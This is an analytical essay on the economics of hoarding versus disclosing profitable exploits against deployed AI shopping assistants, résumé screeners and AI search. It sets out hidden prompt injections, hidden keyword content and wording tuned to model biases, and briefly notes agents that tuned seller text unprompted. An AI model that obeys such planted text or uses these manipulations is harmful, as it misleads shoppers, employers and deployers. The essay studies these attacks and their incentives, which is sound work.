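# Hoarding versus disclosure of profitable exploits against widely deployed AI models

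## Model quirks that pay and the people who find them

Shops, recruiters and search engines increasingly use AI models to decide which products, applicants and web pages people see. Amazon's assistant Rufus recommends products, ChatGPT writes buying guides, and newer AI agents pick a product themselves and need only the customer's approval to buy it, as Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) describe in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*. These models sometimes respond to things unrelated to quality. People who notice this can profit from it, and whether they keep it secret or disclose it affects how long the weakness lasts.

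Suppose a headphone seller changes a listing from "one in ten buyers returns them" to "nine in ten buyers keep them", and an AI shopping assistant starts recommending the headphones more often, even though the price, specifications and return rate are unchanged. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) tested this rewording, among others, in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They showed AI models two matched products and raised the price of the one with the favourable wording until the model chose it only half the time. The premium at that point shows how large a discount the wording is equivalent to, and for the keep-or-return line it was among the largest they found. Several wordings that won at least 95% of choices at equal prices were worth between 1.6% and 21.4% of the price.

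The seller now has to decide whom to tell. The company behind the model would probably like to know, and so would every other headphone seller, but the seller loses the advantage once they all reword their listings.

### Quirks, exploits and the parties involved

A model quirk is an AI model's systematic response to a feature that is irrelevant to the merit of what it is judging. An exploit is a way to use a model quirk or a software flaw for gain. The finder is the person or firm that discovers an exploit, regardless of what they do with it. The developer is the company that trains the model and can change it. The deployer is the business that uses the model to rank, screen or recommend. A shop that rents its model from OpenAI is only a deployer, while Google is both developer and deployer in its own search engine.

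"Nothing to do with merit" is harder to apply than it looks. A model that prefers the cheaper of two identical products is choosing on merit. A claim that 10,000 customers bought something is some evidence of quality if it is true, so Buecheler and colleagues do not treat a response to it as proof of bias. The keep-or-return line is a clearer case because both versions carry the same information. Empty praise is also a fairly clear case. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, added praise with no checkable content to descriptions of software tools that AI agents choose between, and the agents sometimes switched to tools that could not do the task.

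A quirk becomes an exploit only when someone who stands to gain can control what triggers it. Many models favour an option because of its place in a list, for example, but this is of little use to a seller because the platform usually controls the order.

An AI agent can find a profitable quirk without anyone looking for one. *Toolflation* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents, given a neutral instruction, wrote sellers' tool descriptions and tuned them to the buying agents without being asked. A firm could profit this way from a quirk that nobody on its staff has noticed. It may still be responsible if the agent's text breaks the law. In *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for illegal acts by the agents they use.

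### Three kinds of exploit

The crudest kind of exploit is the hidden instruction, a command placed in a document or web page where a model will read it but a person will not see it, such as an order to rate an applicant highly. This can work because AI models cannot reliably tell instructions from the business running them apart from text in the documents they read, as the law firm Mintz (2026) explains in *AI Prompt Injections*.

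An outsider can add hidden or padded content to the material a model processes without giving the model any command. A job applicant might conceal a list of skills or a copy of the job advertisement in a résumé, and the owner of a web page might cram it with search terms. The model then does its normal task on the altered material. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found that hidden content of this sort is far more common than hidden instructions in real résumés.

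In the broad sense, prompt injection is text placed in a document or page to steer the AI model that reads it. Zhang and colleagues apply the term to both hidden instructions and hidden content, while Mintz at one point uses it only for instructions.

The third kind is visible tuning, which means adjusting text or placement that anyone can see to suit a model's biases. The headphone seller's new sentence and Wang's praise are both examples. Much of this tuning looks like good copywriting. Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon product titles, once a jumble of search keywords, are turning into readable phrases because Rufus handles those better. The protein-bar company IQBar is also updating its packaging, since Rufus can read text in images.

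These exploits differ from jailbreaks, though the techniques overlap. A jailbreak is an attempt by a model's own user to get output that the developer has forbidden, such as instructions for a weapon. The finder of an exploit wants a sale, an interview or a higher ranking, and usually gets it through a model that somebody else is using. Unlike a jailbreak, a successful exploit leaves no forbidden text in the developer's logs, only ordinary output such as a recommendation for headphones. The same weakness can serve both purposes. Sellers use appeals to authority and popularity in their listings, and Buecheler and colleagues cite an experiment with 126,000 conversations in which classic persuasion techniques, including these appeals, raised models' compliance in a test of safety behaviour from 35.3% to 51.3%.

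### Which exploits break a rule

Hidden instructions have already drawn penalties. In 2026 a labour court in the Brazilian state of Pará fined two lawyers 10% of the value of the claim for hiding a command to AI systems in a statement of claim. Accounts differ on whose AI the lawyers were targeting. *Lawyers Fined for Attempting to Manipulate Judicial AI System in Pará* (Mintz and the OECD, 2026) describes an attempt to manipulate the court's own system. *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (Elias, Matias Advogados, 2026) describes a command to prepare a superficial defence, which suggests that the opposing lawyers' tools were at least one target. The machine-learning conference ICML lists prompt injection, along with collusion, among the abuses of peer review that can lead to "cascading" rejections without review.

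In *Spam policies for Google web search*, Google bans hidden text and keyword stuffing, and counts attempts to manipulate its AI answers as spam. It may demote or remove offending sites, but these are company terms and carry no fine. Norms are less settled in hiring. A fabricated qualification is a lie whether or not a human can see it, but opinion is divided on hidden text itself. *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (The Star, 2025) quoted a British recruiter who said that some managers consider it a stroke of genius and others consider it deceitful. One applicant in the article received five interview invitations within days of uploading a résumé with a hidden prompt, and at least one rejection from a recruiter who found it.

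Visible tuning is mostly ordinary marketing. Google encourages normal search optimisation in its guide to optimising websites for generative AI features, and tells site owners they don't need to rewrite their pages for AI systems. But a site violates Google's spam policies if it makes separate pages for every variation of a query primarily to manipulate rankings or AI answers. The rule depends on purpose, which is hard to judge from a page, so two sellers could publish much the same text and only one of them would be breaking it.

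The law mostly concerns whether a seller's claims are true. In the United States, a seller who makes false or misleading claims may face a competitor's suit under the Lanham Act and action under the Federal Trade Commission Act and state consumer law, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). American law prohibits material misrepresentations that are likely to mislead a reasonable consumer, and EU law prohibits practices likely to deceive the average consumer, according to Dickinson (2025) in *Consumer Rights and Algorithms*. A true sentence that sways a model but would not sway a human shopper seems to satisfy both standards. Busch (2025), in *Consumer Law for AI Agents*, attributes this difficulty to EU law's assumption that humans make the buying decisions. The law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher make the same point about consumer protection generally in The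 Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*.

So the headphone seller has probably done nothing unlawful, and has less to fear from exposure than the Brazilian lawyers had.

### One quirk, many deployers

Most deployers rent a model from a developer instead of training their own, so they inherit its quirks. A wording that works on one shop's assistant may work on every assistant built on the same model. Job applicants benefit from this without knowing anything about the software, because they send the same résumé to many employers.

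Deployers can customise a rented model, most easily by changing its standing instructions or input format, but these changes do not reliably remove a quirk. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) describes a mock online shop in which AI agents chose among eight products. The agents still preferred certain positions when explicitly told to ignore position, and when given a plain list of product data instead of a web page. Wang warned five models that some tools came from commercial partners, and only one became noticeably less responsive to sales language. Presenting each tool's limits as structured fields and withholding the sales text worked better, so a deployer who knows what to look for has some defence.

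An exploit that works on one model may not work on another, or on a later version of the same model. In Wang's tests, the OpenAI and DeepSeek models favoured the option listed first, while Anthropic's Claude favoured the second. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports that one of nine models never fell for the deal. Visible sales language worked more consistently, as all five models that Wang compared preferred it to a neutral description, though by varying margins. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues saw the model's preference flip from the bottom row of the page to the top. A quirk's value across the whole market depends on how many deployers run the same version of the same model, which none of these experiments measured.

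### The finder's four options

In computer security, a zero-day is a software flaw, or an exploit for it, that the software's maker doesn't know about and so has had zero days to fix. Governments and brokers pay for zero-days, so zero-days are the obvious comparison for secret exploits against AI models.

The term "zero-day" fits models less neatly than software. Software makers can usually tell whether they know about a specific bug, but a model developer may know that its model is swayed by praise without knowing that one particular phrase is worth a tenth of the price in one product category. Hidden instructions are an extreme case. Prompt injection against Microsoft's Bing Chat was public in early 2023, so the general weakness is not a zero-day even when a particular command is new.

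Someone who finds an exploit can use it quietly, as the headphone seller does by keeping the new sentence and explaining it to nobody. They can also sell it, either to one buyer as a secret or to many as a service. Startups such as Profound already openly sell optimisation for AI search, though their services don't necessarily include any secret.

People who find a profitable quirk can publish it, which reveals it to rivals and the model's developer at the same time. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026) reports that TikTok and YouTube videos teach job applicants the hidden-text trick, and that free templates generate the text for them. Researchers also publish quirks, but for different reasons. *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (Marketplace, 2026) describes a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real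 products.

Someone who finds a profitable quirk can instead report it to the developer. Google has a form for reporting sites that break its spam policies, but it is better suited to a competitor reporting a cheat than to a finder describing a quirk.

Hoarding means keeping an exploit secret to continue using it or to sell it. Disclosure means telling the developer or the public about the exploit. Selling is hard to classify because an exploit can stay secret when sold to one client but not when taught in a course sold to thousands. A finder can also hoard an exploit at first and publish it once it is no longer profitable.

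### Four dates

Four dates describe how long a weakness stays invisible:

- First use is the day someone first employs the exploit for gain.
- First public description is the day anyone outside the circle of users could have read about it.
- First knowledge by the developer is the day the company that can change the model learns of it.
- Working countermeasure is the day a change to the model, or a filter around it, stops the exploit from paying.

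The time to detection runs from the first use of an exploit to when the developer learns of it. The dates may not follow the order of the list. A researcher may describe a quirk before anyone profits from it, or a developer may find it in internal tests. An update like the one to Gemini 2.5 Flash could even end an exploit the developer never knew about.

Public descriptions of an exploit are dated, and outsiders can test whether it still works, but its first use is much harder to establish. The finder has strong reason to hide it, and the resulting sale or interview looks like any other. Visible text tuned to a model may be undetectable even in hindsight because it is indistinguishable from ordinary advertising. Hidden text can be found later, but only if someone kept the documents and thought to search them. The recruiting company hireEZ had résumés going back to July 2019, and Zhang and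 colleagues searched them years afterwards. An archive like this can show only that first use came no later than the earliest example in it. Even that example may mislead. ChatGPT came out in 2022, so anyone who hid keywords in a résumé in 2019 would have been targeting older matching software. Some applicants may also have used a template without knowing that it contained hidden text.

A developer may never announce when it first learned of an exploit, so public documents can only show the latest date by which it knew. On 15 May 2026 Google clarified that its existing spam policies cover AI answers, as PPC Land (2026) reported in *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*, but staff had presumably known about attempts to manipulate those answers for some time. Often a deployer notices first. The court in Pará caught the lawyers' hidden command itself, and hireEZ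 built detectors into its own products. Neither case shows when, or whether, the developer of the underlying model heard about the exploit.

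## Why a finder keeps quiet, sells or reports: the economic theory

The headphone seller's secret sentence brings in extra profit every month, but that income could stop at any time. Reporting the sentence to the developer would end the income but might earn a single payment. Which option is worth more depends on a few quantities.

### What silence is worth

Let p be the extra profit per month from the exploit, compared with a world in which the quirk did not exist. Let r be the discount rate, the monthly rate at which the finder marks down money that arrives later. Let h be the hazard rate, the chance per month that a still-working exploit stops working or comes to light. A dollar of profit due in t months is then worth e^(−rt) × e^(−ht) today. The e^(−rt) allows for the wait, and the e^(−ht) is the chance that the exploit survives that long. Adding this up over all future months gives a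 simple result:

value of silence = p / (r + h)

Reporting is worth B + R, where B is the bounty and R is the money value of the reputation the finder gains. The finder does better by keeping quiet whenever p / (r + h) is larger than B + R.

If p = $2,000, r = 0.01 and h = 0.11, silence is worth 2,000 / 0.12, or about $16,700. That is more than three times a bounty of $5,000, even though the exploit lasts only nine months on average. The bounty is worth more only if r + h exceeds 0.4. With r at 0.01, h would have to exceed 0.39 a month, which means the exploit would last less than about eleven weeks on average.

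The hazard rate is the sum of three separate risks. The developer may detect the exploit and block it. Somebody else may find the same quirk independently (rediscovery) and expose it. The developer may also remove the quirk by accident when updating the model, much as Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preferred row between versions. In the example, detection might contribute 0.02, rediscovery 0.04 and updates 0.05.

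It matters whether an accidental update or detection is the larger risk, because an update costs the finder only future profit, while detection may also bring a penalty. If the monthly chance of detection is d and the penalty is F, silence is worth (p − dF) / (r + h). A seller who would lose $50,000 by being removed from search results should value silence at about $8,300 instead of $16,700, and a loss above $70,000 would make the $5,000 bounty the better choice. The penalty is probably close to zero for a seller who has only reworded a true sentence. It is much larger for someone hiding instructions in a court filing, though that person may also fear that reporting would amount to a confession.

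If the developer offers neither money nor credit, B + R is zero, and reporting is not worthwhile at any hazard rate unless the finder fears a penalty.

A slow repair can favour reporting if the finder may keep using the quirk until it is fixed. Suppose the developer takes two months on average to fix a reported quirk. The hazard rate after a report is then 0.61, and the finder collects about $3,200 in remaining profit on top of the bounty. Reporting now earns more than silence once h exceeds about 0.25. A sensible bounty programme would presumably forbid finders from using a quirk after reporting it.

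The formula has no term for conscience, but one is easy to add. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, suggest treating an ethical objection as a cost of exploitation that varies from person to person. They cite a hacker who turned down "life-changing money" from a mysterious buyer as someone for whom that cost was very large. Guilt probably does little to restrain someone like the headphone seller, because the seller's sentence is true and no single shopper loses much.

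### What happens as rivals learn the trick

So far only one seller has known the exploit. Suppose four headphone sellers split a monthly profit of $8,000 equally, and the new sentence makes an AI shopping assistant three times as likely to recommend a listing. If only one seller uses the sentence, its listing has three times the weight of each of its three rivals' listings, so it takes half the sales and earns $4,000 instead of $2,000. Suppose also that updates contribute 0.05 to the hazard rate and that each seller who uses the sentence adds 0.06, because every extra listing gives somebody another chance to notice.

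| Sellers using it | Monthly profit of a user | Monthly profit of a non-user | Gain over no quirk (p) | Hazard rate (h) | Value of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,000 | $1,333 | $2,000 | 0.11 | $16,700 |
| 2 | $3,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0.17 | $5,600 |
| 3 | $2,400 | $800 | $400 | 0.23 | $1,700 |
| 4 | $2,000 | n/a | $0 | 0.29 | $0 |

The last column assumes that the number of users stays constant. Silence is still worth more than a $5,000 bounty with two users, but less with three. A finder who expects the trick to spread should therefore value silence at less than the table suggests. Economists would call this loss of value saturation, and experiments are needed to measure how steep it is for real quirks.

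A rival who discovers the trick while only one seller is using it earns $1,333 a month. Copying it would raise this to $3,000, while getting the developer to remove the quirk would raise it only to $2,000, so the rival copies. The last seller to discover the trick earns $800 a month and would earn $2,000 by either copying or reporting, so even a small bounty makes reporting the better choice. If nobody reports the quirk, it can persist after it has stopped benefiting anyone, because a seller who dropped the sentence while the other three kept it would fall back to $800.

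All this assumes that the prize is fixed, as when sellers compete for one top recommendation or applicants for one vacancy. If the sentence instead brought in customers who would otherwise have bought nothing, a second user would reduce the first user's profit very little, apart from raising the hazard rate, so secrecy would matter less.

### When every rival manipulates

Widespread use of an exploit can also shrink the total gain available to its users. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) asked the AI search engines Bing Copilot and Perplexity to recommend one of four competing products, and varied how many of the product pages contained a manipulation. A seller who wasn't yet manipulating did better by starting, no matter how many others already were. But once they all did it, they all got fewer recommendations than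 if nobody had. Claude 3 Opus, the model tested through Perplexity, often refused to recommend any product when the pages contained several manipulations.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but if all do so, they end up worse off than if all had held back. The experiment used fictitious products and queries that directed the search engines to the researchers' own site, so it leaves out the work of getting a page into the search results. Most of the manipulations were also explicit instructions, which give a model more grounds for refusal than four sellers merely improving their wording.

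Sellers who meet every month might hold back for fear of retaliation. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, models this as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two sellers share a market worth 1 per round. Manipulating costs c and succeeds with probability q. The payoffs per round are:

- 1/2 for each seller if neither manipulates
- 1/2 + q/2 − c for a lone manipulator, and (1 − q)/2 for the victim
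- 1/2 − (1 − β)q²/2 − c for each seller if both manipulate

Here β is the fraction of the market's value that remains when both manipulations succeed and spoil the recommendations. Each seller holds back until the other manipulates, and from then on manipulates forever. Let δ be the value of a dollar in the next round relative to a dollar now. Hu shows that restraint lasts only if

δ ≥ (q − 2c) / (q + (1 − β)q²)

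A stronger defence can make matters worse. With a success rate of q = 0.8, c = 0.01 and β = 0.4, the threshold for δ is about 0.66, so two sellers with δ = 0.7 will hold back. If the developer halves the success rate to 0.4, the threshold rises to about 0.77 and the same sellers start manipulating. The chance that both manipulations succeed has fallen from 64% to 16%, so a war between the sellers does less damage and the threat of one is a weaker deterrent. Hu also describes "futile defense regions", where a cap on the success rate achieves nothing because it is above the rate a manipulator would choose anyway.

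Restraint looks unlikely for ordinary businesses that tune visible text. The text costs little to write and probably does little to spoil the recommendations, so β is close to 1. With β = 0.9 and the original success rate, the threshold for δ is about 0.90. Retaliation hurts only while the exploit works, so δ must also include the chance that the exploit survives. With the earlier r = 0.01 and h = 0.11, δ is about 0.89, just too low for restraint. Sellers in Hu's model can also see whether the other has manipulated, but real sellers see only rankings, citations and traffic. Hu acknowledges that this makes restraint harder.

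The larger problem with applying Hu's game here is that both sellers know how to manipulate from the start. If only one knows, that seller has an advantage and faces no dilemma. The game therefore better describes what happens after a secret has leaked. It also leaves out the option of reporting the weakness to the developer. In the example with q = 0.8 and β = 0.4, each seller earns about 0.30 per round when both manipulate, and would earn 0.50 if the developer removed the weakness. Adding the option to report suggests that reports should come late, from sellers who have lost their advantage or never had one.

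### Sellers, applicants and consultants

A seller who faces the same few rivals every month has the strongest reason to keep an exploit secret, because the exploit brings in profit repeatedly and any rival who learns it takes some of that profit.

A job applicant stops needing the trick once hired, which works like an additional hazard. If the search takes three months on average, this adds about 0.33 to h. Even with the same p of $2,000 a month, silence is then worth about $4,400, which is less than the $5,000 bounty, and it is worth nothing after the job offer. Sharing the trick does the applicant little harm even during the search, because most of the people who learn it are applying for different jobs. The theory therefore predicts that applicants will share tricks freely, as the makers of the TikTok tutorials do. It does not predict that they will report the tricks to developers, since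 a video can bring an audience and a private report usually can't.

Selling the trick makes sense when the buyer is not a rival. If the headphone seller tells a kettle maker, p stays at $2,000 but h rises to 0.17, so the value of the headphone seller's silence falls by about $5,600, to $11,100. The kettle maker could earn as much from the trick, so any price between $5,600 and $11,100 leaves both better off.

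A consultant has no headphones to sell, so the only loss from sharing the secret is that it is likely to stop working sooner. With one client earning $2,000 a month from it, the secret is worth $16,700. With ten clients in separate product categories, the hazard rate rises to 0.65 and the secret is worth about $30,300 in total, or $3,000 per client. The total cannot pass $33,300, however many clients sign up. A consultant therefore earns more from several unrelated clients than from one, but each new client shortens the time the others can expect to use the secret. Selling makes the most sense when the finder has no good way to use the secret personally.

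### Why a secret is hard to sell

These sums assume that a buyer will pay what the secret is worth. Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) explains why that is difficult. Under Arrow's information paradox, a buyer cannot tell what information is worth without seeing it, and no longer needs to pay after seeing it. A buyer can also easily copy the information and pass it on. Arrow concluded that, without legal protection, the original owner can keep an effective monopoly only by using the information themselves, which amounts to an argument for hoarding. But he added that the owner may not be able to exploit it as well as others could, which is true of the consultant.

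Arrow thought that information should ideally be free to everyone once it exists, since a better production method isn't used up when another producer adopts it. This part of his argument doesn't carry over to model quirks, because a fourth headphone seller who learns the sentence makes no better headphones. Telling the developer, rather than other sellers, could help shoppers.

The security researcher Charlie Miller ran into Arrow's paradox when he tried to sell two zero-days, one of them with some success. In *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007), he explains that even a vague description can give a flaw away, because an expert buyer will then know where to look. If the seller demonstrates the exploit on the buyer's computer, the buyer can record it. A demonstration on the seller's computer proves little, because the seller may have tampered with the machine. Prices were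 also unclear, and the estimates he collected for a flaw in Internet Explorer ranged from $5,000 to $250,000. A buyer who paid for exclusive rights had no way to enforce them, because the seller still knew the secret.

Delays made these problems worse. A broker told Miller that sales to high-end buyers usually took one to two months and sometimes more than four. At the illustrative hazard rate of 0.11, an exploit has a 36% chance of losing its value during a four-month sale. Miller advised assuming that the secret could get out any day.

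A consultant can avoid some of these problems by selling the results of a model quirk rather than the quirk itself. The consultant rewrites a client's listing, shows that the assistant now recommends it more often, and charges for the improvement without explaining it. The client can read the new text but may not be able to tell which of twenty changes caused the improvement. A trade in model quirks would therefore probably look more like marketing services than like the trade in zero-days.

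Miller also discusses five kinds of market for software flaws proposed by the researcher Rainer Böhme: bug challenges, in which the software's maker pays for reports; auctions run by the maker; brokers; cyber-insurance; and exploit derivatives, which are contracts that pay a fixed sum if a security event occurs. A finder could buy these contracts, publish the flaw and collect, so disclosure would pay even if the maker offered nothing. Miller doubts that such a market would attract enough traders, and expects others to copy any well-known expert who started buying. For model quirks, traders would also have to define the event by agreeing on how far a sentence must shift an assistant's choices, and for which products, before the contract pays.

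Another weakness of brokers is that they may have an incentive to leak information, which could leave society worse off. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) attributes this finding to Kannan and Telang, who compared a market of profit-seeking brokers with a public coordinator that handles reports for everyone's benefit. One reason may be that a broker selling protection gains when people who haven't subscribed are in danger. The parallel with model quirks is loose because a marketing consultant's clients are buying an advantage, not protection, but the consultant also profits when businesses that haven't signed up fall behind.

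### The race between researchers and attackers

Gal-Or and colleagues ask how much a software company should pay for reports of flaws. In their model, the company first announces its bounties and its release date. Ethical and malicious hackers then decide how hard to search for a severe flaw, and only the first to find it gets a reward. An ethical hacker who finds it first receives the bounty B plus reputation R. If a malicious hacker finds it first, that hacker receives an illicit gain W and the company suffers a loss L. Each hacker searches harder when the reward is larger relative to the cost of effort, and less hard when more hackers are searching.

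The first of their main results is a formula for the best bounty:

B = ½ [L + (c_w / c_b) W − R] − ½ c_w X

Here c_w and c_b measure the cost of effort for ethical and malicious hackers, and X depends on how many people are searching and how likely the software is to contain a flaw. The best bounty rises by 50 cents for every extra dollar the company stands to lose. It also rises with the attackers' gain, and falls by 50 cents for every dollar's worth of reputation the company can offer instead. They also find that a bounty programme raises the company's expected profit whenever the conditions for running one hold, because it makes an ethical hacker more likely to find the flaw first, which replaces some large losses with smaller payments.

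These conditions are hard to meet for model quirks. A programme is feasible only if the attackers' advantage, W/c_b − R/c_w, falls within a range at most 2L/c_w wide, where L is the company's own loss. The range therefore narrows as L shrinks and disappears when L is zero. When an assistant recommends the wrong headphones, the shopper and the rival sellers bear most of the loss. The developer loses only if customers, regulators or deployers notice and care. Under this economic model, developers therefore have little reason to pay for reports of such quirks, even where the total harm is large.

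Gal-Or and colleagues argue that a successful attack often alerts the company, which then closes the flaw to everyone else. This assumption also fits badly here, because a seller's success produces only an ordinary recommendation. The developer may learn nothing, and several sellers can use the quirk at once. That favours disclosure, since a researcher who finds the quirk a year later can still report it, and a bounty can still do some good.

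The model also fixes in advance who is ethical and who is malicious, with people who switch sides left to future work. The headphone seller is neither type, and would report for a high enough price. Park and Park argue that this matters less than it seems, because one can let everyone choose and then label those who report as good. That works for a single decision, but in the four-seller example the same person hoards while two sellers use the trick and would take the bounty once three do, so the label changes over time.

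Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, point out two further gaps. In the main version of the race, a hacker's optimal effort does not depend on how hard rivals search, so they use an alternative version in which it does. The original also leaves out the company's cost of sorting through reports, which they add to study rules against spam. That cost could be high for model quirks, since anyone can claim that a phrase sways a model and checking the claim takes many trials.

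Park and Park's own model concerns who looks for flaws. They compare open systems, which are easy to examine, with closed ones, which are costly. If an exploiter expects to make $5,000 from a flaw and an honest researcher expects $1,000, an examination that costs $2,000 deters only the researcher. They prove that exploiters are more likely to be the first to find flaws in a closed system than in an open one, if enough people are searching and exploiters tend to gain more than honest researchers. The proof assumes that at least some honest researchers can examine open systems for free.

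The argument is probably stronger for shopping assistants. Park and Park assume that both sides face the same costs of examining a closed system, but a seller gets evidence about the assistant from monthly sales figures without extra work, while an outside researcher has to set up an experiment.

A seller may also use an exploit without knowing it. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026), six simulated sellers learned by trial and error how aggressively to tune their product descriptions, and a simulated platform learned how to rank them. They learned which choices were profitable but not why. A seller who doesn't know it is using an exploit can't report it, however large the bounty.

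The simulation also suggests that shoppers and platforms may not always want the quirk removed. When only the sellers learned, shoppers were 9.6% better off, measured by the quality of what they bought minus its price. Better sellers had higher margins and could spend more on tuning, so the tuned listings tended to be the good ones. When the platform learned as well, it gave heavy weight to sellers' payments for prominence, and shoppers were 37.1% worse off. Affonso used a formula with biases set to match published measurements instead of a real AI model, so the percentages are only a rough guide. But a platform that earns money from a quirk has a reason to leave it alone even after someone reports it.

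## Evidence from software zero-days: buyers, prices and lifetimes

The hazard rates in the headphone example were only illustrative. Secret software flaws have a longer record, with real buyers and several attempts to measure how long a flaw stays secret. Most of those attempts predate AI systems that find flaws on their own, so their figures are historical rather than current estimates.

### Who buys

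Zero-days are sold in white, grey and black markets. White-market buyers want the flaws fixed. They include software makers that pay bug bounties, and Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws and reports them to the makers. Grey-market buyers are mostly governments and their contractors, who use flaws for spying or police work and want them to stay secret. Black-market buyers are criminals.

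The research firm Exodus Intelligence sells zero-days for both defence and attack, and once supplied a Firefox exploit to a law-enforcement customer, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. Vasek and Castellucci's *Strategically Holding Back Bugs and Patches* describes brokers who buy exploits from researchers and sell them to the highest bidder, including countries that use them on dissidents' devices. Other firms, such as Cellebrite, keep the exploit and rent out the access it gives. The marketing consultant who sells results without explaining them has a similar business.

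Castellucci also tells a story about how easily a sale can go wrong. Colleagues overheard a drunk person in a bar boasting about a plan to sell a flaw in Apple's software to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, for "half a million". Castellucci built a working exploit from their account and had the details passed anonymously to Apple, which released a fix. Miller had warned that a vague description could give a flaw away, and in this case Castellucci needed only a secondhand one.

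### Prices and terms

In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek puts the highest price at $7 million to $9 million, for a chain of exploits that takes over a modern smartphone without its owner touching anything. The highest offer was $1.5 million in 2016 and $2.5 million in 2019. Exploits for the Chrome and Safari browsers sell for about $3 million. Vlcek names no brokers, and his company, AISLE, sells a system for finding flaws, so he has a commercial reason to stress their value.

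Older price figures are also uncertain. A 2017 RAND Corporation study of zero-days put the price of a rare iPhone exploit chain at $1 million. According to Threatpost, the researchers acknowledged that prices were largely unknown and varied enormously with the buyer and the market. They also found that demand influenced the price more than labour did. An exploit could be expensive because it was the only one known in a product, or because a customer needed it soon.

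Bounties seem to be much lower than broker prices. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) describes a chain of three Chrome flaws that the security company XBOW assembled in six days. Google has since fixed all three. If $250,000 is roughly what Google would pay for such a chain, a broker offers about twelve times as much. Some of the difference may pay for extra work, since an exploit meant for use has to keep working on several versions of the software.

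Vlcek argues that an exploit's value comes entirely from exclusivity and falls towards zero once everyone knows the flaw. Miller found that buyers struggle to enforce exclusivity. One remedy is to pay in stages. For example, a buyer could offer $30,000 a month for as long as the software's maker remains unaware of the flaw. With a discount rate of 0.01 and a hazard rate of 0.09, those payments are worth $300,000 by the earlier formula. A seller who received $300,000 at once could then report the flaw for a bounty and lose nothing, whereas a seller on monthly payments would give up future payments worth $300,000.

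Monthly payments also discourage the seller from selling to a second buyer. If that buyer's activity doubled the hazard rate, the first buyer's payments would be worth about $158,000, and the second sale would have to bring in more than $142,000 for the seller to come out ahead. The seller also bears the loss if a stranger finds the flaw. Contracts in this trade are mostly private, so it is hard to say how many use monthly payments.

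A consultant on a monthly retainer has similar incentives. A client pays the consultant for as long as a shopping assistant keeps recommending the client's kettles, so the consultant would lose the fee by publishing or reporting the exploit.

### Why defenders keep flaws secret too

People other than criminals and spies also keep flaws secret. Vasek and Castellucci point to anti-fraud teams, which sometimes rely on a bug to recognise particular users and would lose that ability if they reported it. An online shop could likewise keep quiet about a model quirk that helps it spot AI agents among its visitors. Security testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems, may also keep a private set of flaws to use on the next client.

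Other finders stay silent because reporting is unpleasant. They may have to fill in forms, sign a confidentiality agreement and exchange emails for less than their usual hourly rate. Some companies retaliate against the person who reports. The cryptocurrency project Iota publicly smeared researchers who had reported a bug, and Castellucci never released the details of an attack on the BitFi cryptocurrency wallet after its maker responded with personal attacks.

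Delaying a report can also be profitable. The investment firm Muddy Waters bet against the shares of a medical device company and then released information about flaws in its products. This resembles Böhme's exploit derivatives, but uses ordinary shares instead of a special contract. It would probably not work for the headphone quirk, since one badly chosen pair of headphones is unlikely to affect an AI developer's share price.

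Waiting can also fail. One team found a flaw that let people run their own software on a Nintendo console and kept it secret, hoping Nintendo would stop supporting the device and never fix it. Someone else found the flaw, and Nintendo fixed it two years later.

A software maker may knowingly leave a flaw unfixed. Microsoft Excel still treats 1900 as a leap year because an old rival program did and correcting the error would break other things. Open redirects, which are web links that send visitors on to a different site, are a closer parallel to model quirks. Search spammers use them to disguise where their links lead, and Google has explained publicly why it does not fix them. An AI developer could reasonably decide not to fix a model's mild preference for cheerful wording.

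Governments face the decision on a larger scale. In the United States, officials from several agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for intelligence and police work. The National Security Agency has said that it discloses 91% of the flaws it finds, though Motherboard notes that the figure seems to describe the agency's own procedure rather than the interagency one. Clary (2017) argued in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* that if others rarely rediscover flaws and the flaws stay secret long enough, officials acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose.

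### How long a secret lasted

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, uses data on 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. A private research group, some of whose members had worked for governments, provided the data on condition of anonymity. The exploits targeted products from 64 software makers, most often Microsoft and Linux.

The researchers checked which of the underlying flaws had since become public. Many had not, and averaging only the lifetimes of those that had would have left out the longest-lived ones. They therefore used Kaplan–Meier analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Each exploit counts as surviving for as long as the data show that it did, and then drops out of the calculation.

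The average life expectancy was 6.9 years, which corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.012 a month. A quarter of the exploits lasted less than 1.51 years and a quarter lasted more than 9.53. If the hazard rate had been constant, as the earlier formula assumes, a quarter would have lasted less than 2.0 years and a quarter more than 9.6. The assumption fits fairly well, although somewhat more exploits were short-lived than it predicts. At 0.012 a month, the headphone seller's silence would be worth roughly $90,000 instead of $16,700.

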